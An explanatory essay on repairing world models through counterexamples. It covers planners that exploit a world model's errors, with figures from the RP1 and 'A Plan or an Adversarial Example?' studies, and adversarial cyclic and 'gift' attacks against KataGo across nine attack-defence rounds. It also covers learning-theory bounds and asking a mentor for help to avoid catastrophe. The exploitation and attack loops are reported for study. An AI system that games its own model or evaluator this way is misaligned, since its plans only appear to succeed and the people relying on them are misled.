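*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* reports success rates before and after the repairs for a simulated arm that must move a cube to a goal position. The planner, RP1, is a neural network that learns to improve plans inside a frozen world model. One of the two world models, LeWM, predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed.

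In each repair round, the planners ran 3,600 episodes. The team mixed these half and half with the original data, finetuned the world model and retrained the planner.

| World model | Success before | Success after | Adjusted score before | Adjusted score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4 | 88.6 |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6 | 84.8 |

Because 56% of episodes succeed even if the arm does nothing, the adjusted score measures how much of the remaining 44 percentage points the planner gains.

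The team ran two rounds and reported whichever did better on separate validation tasks. With PLDM, validation success was 83.25% after the first round and 90.33% after the second, so stopping after one round would have left it seven points lower. With LeWM it barely changed, going from 93.00% to 92.75%. The planner may have run out of exploits it could find, the remaining failures may have had other causes, or the second repair may have introduced about as many errors as it removed. A success rate isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. The paper concludes that finetuning reduces exploitation without eliminating it, and that "characterizing when it recurs remains open".

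### Longer searches, worse plans

A team can also measure how often its planner ends up with an exploit. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this in three published world models in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. One of their planners, the cross-entropy method (CEM), samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that the model rates best, samples new ones around them, and repeats this 30 times. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every repetition. If an earlier plan reached the goal and the final one doesn't, the search has replaced a working plan with one that only looks better in the model. The adversarial rate is the share of problems solved at some point in the search that the final plan fails to solve.

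On a task called Wall, an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. With the world model DINO-WM, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 repetitions, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model's predicted cost for these plans kept falling. CEM solved 122 of the 148 problems at some point and then lost 64 of them, an adversarial rate of 52%.

Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Seven had rates between 14% and 68%, and the other six had at most 8%. In four cases they tried both CEM and a second common planner, MPPI, on the same model and task:

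| World model and task | Adversarial rate with CEM | Adversarial rate with MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 52% | 68% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | 14% | 32% |
| LeWM, Cube | 16% | 17% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | 7% | 7% |

A team that changes its planner will therefore probably find a different number of exploits, even if the model stays the same. The rate also leaves out problems that no plan ever solved, such as the other 26 on Wall, even if the model predicted success on them.

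On Wall, the models' predicted cost separated failing plans from working ones about as well as a coin toss, and no other score that Tian and colleagues tried was reliable. They had to execute the plans to find out which ones worked.

The exploits on Wall were traced to the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record a move of only one unit. The model learned both, and the planner exploited the contradiction with actions that were too large. Finetuning on corrected positions cut CEM's adversarial rate from 52% to 5% and raised its success rate from 39% to 82%. The same finetuning on the original positions reached only 42% success on a subset of 50 problems. Another round of retraining achieves little if the recorded outcomes it uses are wrong.

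Tian and colleagues also repaired the planner without changing the model. A small network takes two successive predicted states and estimates the total action needed to get from one to the other. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't match this estimate. On Wall, this cut CEM's adversarial rate to 10% and raised its success rate to 76%. In a patching loop, such a check reduces the number of exploits people see without correcting any of the model's errors, so a drop in logged exploits after adding one is not evidence that the model has improved.

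### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) studies a loop in which new attacks kept appearing against KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. KataGo is a player, not a world model, so an exploit here is a strategy that beats it. In the best-known exploit, the cyclic attack, KataGo misjudges whether the opponent can capture a ring-shaped group of its stones. The adversary that first used this attack loses to human amateurs, yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo.

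KataGo's developers began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022. The patched program defended well against the original adversary, so researchers trained new adversaries. In the table, "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

| KataGo version | Attack | Games won by the attacker | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the patches | original cyclic attack | 97% | 4,096 |
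| May 2023 | retrained cyclic attack | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | retrained cyclic attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | "gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| May 2024 | cyclic attack with a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

Tseng and colleagues also automated the loop and ran it for nine rounds. In each round, they trained the defender until it stopped improving, playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker, and then trained the attacker against the new defender. With enough search, each defender beat the attacker it had trained against, and the last defender beat all the earlier attackers. But the ninth attacker won 42% of its games against the last defender at 65,536 visits. The team then trained a new attacker outside the loop, using less than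 5% as much computation as the defender. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

All nine attackers used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A human who understands one of these attacks can defend against the others about as easily. The network seems to have learned each variant more or less separately, so the loop resembles the keypad, where each report rules out only one code.

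Nine rounds don't show that the attacks would go on forever. A Go board has finitely many positions, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. They think defending against a large enough collection of attacks might be enough, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

Changing the architecture didn't help either. The team replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, trained it by self-play, and found a cyclic attack that won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never learn to judge rings of stones. The KataGo project began moving its self-play to transformers in August 2026, but that change alone is little reason to expect the cyclic attacks to stop.

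### Why an unsuccessful search is not an acceptance

Angluin's teacher accepts a model only if it has no errors, whereas a search for exploits may find none because the search was poor. In the Go experiment, the fifth, sixth and eighth defenders looked robust because the attackers trained against them won relatively few games. The ninth attacker later beat all three, even when the defenders searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. A team that had stopped after any of those rounds would have wrongly concluded that its defender was robust.

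Search settings can hide exploits in the same way. In the standard evaluation for Wall, the planner stops searching after 10 repetitions, executes its plan, and then makes a new one. CEM reaches 88% by its second plan under these settings, but only 39% after a single long search with the same faulty model. If a team later buys faster computers and lets the planner search longer, exploits may return even though the model hasn't changed.

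Even a perfect search shows only that the best plan for the current task works, since it can leave errors like the gridworld's imaginary wall untested. Unlike a month without new exploits, a uniform bound can certify that the team has seen the last one.

### Random tests in place of the teacher

Angluin's substitute for the teacher is a batch of random tests, all of which the model has to pass. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) gives Angluin's number of tests for the $i$-th submitted model as

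$$q_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right) \right\rceil,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate the team will tolerate and $\delta$ is the probability that the procedure accepts a worse model.

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) shows that a model that is wrong on a fraction of at least $\varepsilon$ of random inputs passes $q$ independent tests with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^q$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon q}$. The team doesn't know in advance how many models it will submit, so it has to divide $\delta$ among all possible rounds. *On the Usability of Probably Approximately Correct Implication Bases* (2017) explains the usual choice, which is to let the $i$-th batch fail with probability $\delta/2^i$, because $\delta/2 + \delta/4 + \dots$ never adds up to more than $\delta$. Setting $e^{-\varepsilon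 q} = \delta/2^i$ and solving for $q$ gives the formula.

The robot arm with three unknown 16-bit parameters allows at most 48 counterexamples and therefore 49 submitted models. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first model needs 369 tests and the forty-ninth needs 3,696. The whole loop takes at most about 99,600 tests, and usually far fewer, because a batch ends as soon as one test fails.

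The result is weaker than a teacher's acceptance. Angluin showed that any efficient learner that uses only equivalence queries can be turned into an efficient learner from random examples, but the reverse conversion isn't always possible.

The guarantee limits the simulator's error rate on random test loads, but not on the loads the planner picks. In the gripper example, suppose the real margin is 500 grams, the simulator's is 505, and the tests use random loads from 0 to 1,023 grams above the rated weight. The simulator is wrong about five of the 1,024 loads, or 0.5%, which is within the tolerance. It passes all 369 tests about one time in six. The planner then picks the heaviest load the simulator allows, 505 grams above the rated weight, and the gripper drops it every time.

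The team can avoid this by drawing random tasks instead of random inputs. For each task, the planner makes its plan in the current model and the robot executes it. If 369 plans in a row work, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 1% on the planner's failure rate for tasks drawn the same way. After a repair the planner will choose different plans, so the old results no longer apply and the new model needs its own batch of tests. The bound also stops applying if someone changes the planner, its search budget or the mix of tasks.

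The humanoid's ten trials are far too few for this. Even if all ten had succeeded, the result would be consistent, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 26%. The humanoid's training episodes last 6.4 seconds, so 369 runs of that length would take about 40 minutes, plus the time to put the box back.

### Signs that a bound does not apply

If a team has a bound and the number of counterexamples exceeds it, at least one assumption behind it is false. A thirteenth counterexample in the gridworld means the room isn't in the model class, a report was wrong, or the repairs didn't keep earlier corrections. Most teams have no usable bound and must rely on other signs.

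The most direct sign that the class lacks the target is that no candidate fits all the reports. Suppose the gridworld has a one-way door. In one log the robot passes through it going east, and in another it bumps into something going west. No arrangement of ordinary walls fits both logs. Slipping wheels could also produce this pair of logs, so the team should first repeat both moves. If the results stay the same, the class lacks the target. This sign may never appear with a very large network, which can fit almost any set of reports, including false ones.

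A patching loop can run forever even if some candidate always fits the reports so far. Suppose an exit gate lets out only as many people as have come in, and any number can come in. A finite automaton has too few states to keep count, so each candidate fails on a larger crowd and the learner keeps adding states. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) handles such systems by setting a maximum number of rounds in advance. The learner then returns its latest automaton, which may be a useful approximation but carries no guarantee.

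Another sign is that old exploits return after retraining. The team can easily check for this by replaying every earlier exploit in the new model, without using the robot. In the Go experiment, the defenders rarely reached a 100% win rate against the attackers they had just trained against. A returning exploit shows that the repair rule doesn't preserve its corrections, but the class may still contain the target. To find out whether the rule or the class is at fault, the team can train for longer on the reported transitions alone. If the network then reproduces them all, the ordinary finetuning was too weak.

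New errors after a repair are weaker evidence, since a sound repair rule can cause them too. Suppose the gripper's real margin is 3 grams and the builders submit $h_4$. The gripper drops 4 grams, and the optimal rule moves on to $h_2$. $h_4$ was right that the gripper holds 3 grams and $h_2$ is wrong about it, but the loop is still within its limit of three counterexamples. Two errors that alternate are the pattern to worry about. With the one-way door, adding a wall corrects the westward move and breaks the eastward one, and removing the wall does the opposite.

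### What remains when the target is outside the class

If no candidate is right, a team can still aim for low regret, meaning few mistakes beyond those of the best single candidate. For a class of Littlestone dimension $d$ with yes-or-no answers, the best guarantee on expected regret over $T$ trials is on the order of $\sqrt{dT}$. Ignoring a constant factor, with $d = 12$ this is about 350 extra mistakes over 10,000 trials and about 3,500 over a million. The extra mistakes become rarer but may never stop.

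The best candidate's own mistakes are added to this, and they can grow without limit. If half the robot's trips through the one-way door go east and half go west, every arrangement of walls is wrong about half of them. The guarantee also doesn't cover a planner that searches the finished model, and neither does the bound for drawing one stored model at random.

Enlarging the class is often better. If each of the gridworld's twelve borders can block either direction independently, there are $2^{24}$ candidates and the limit rises from 12 counterexamples to 24. The larger class includes one-way doors, so the loop is again guaranteed to end.

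### Exploits that cannot be undone

All these bounds limit the number of failures, but not how severe each one is. The humanoid's exploits were safe to run because, at worst, its hand closed on nothing. A limit of twelve failures doesn't help a team whose robot will be destroyed by the first.

Stopping a plan at the first wrong prediction, as Mehta and colleagues do, limits the damage if the early steps are harmless. If one step can be fatal, the robot has to ask before taking it. On the floor with one weak tile among 1,024, a robot that predicts "every tile holds" falls once, while one that asks someone about each new tile before stepping on it never falls but may have to ask 1,023 questions.

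Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study this trade-off in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their setting, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over the whole run. Small risks that barely change the average can greatly reduce the product. For example, an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. The learner can ask a mentor what to do and apply the answer to similar situations.

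"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, a learner must either keep asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. If the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary online setting, such as one with finite Littlestone dimension, the paper gives an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero as the run gets longer. This is a class of possible mentor policies, not of world models. The learner aims only to do about as well as the mentor, so it has no protection against a fatal plan that the mentor would approve.
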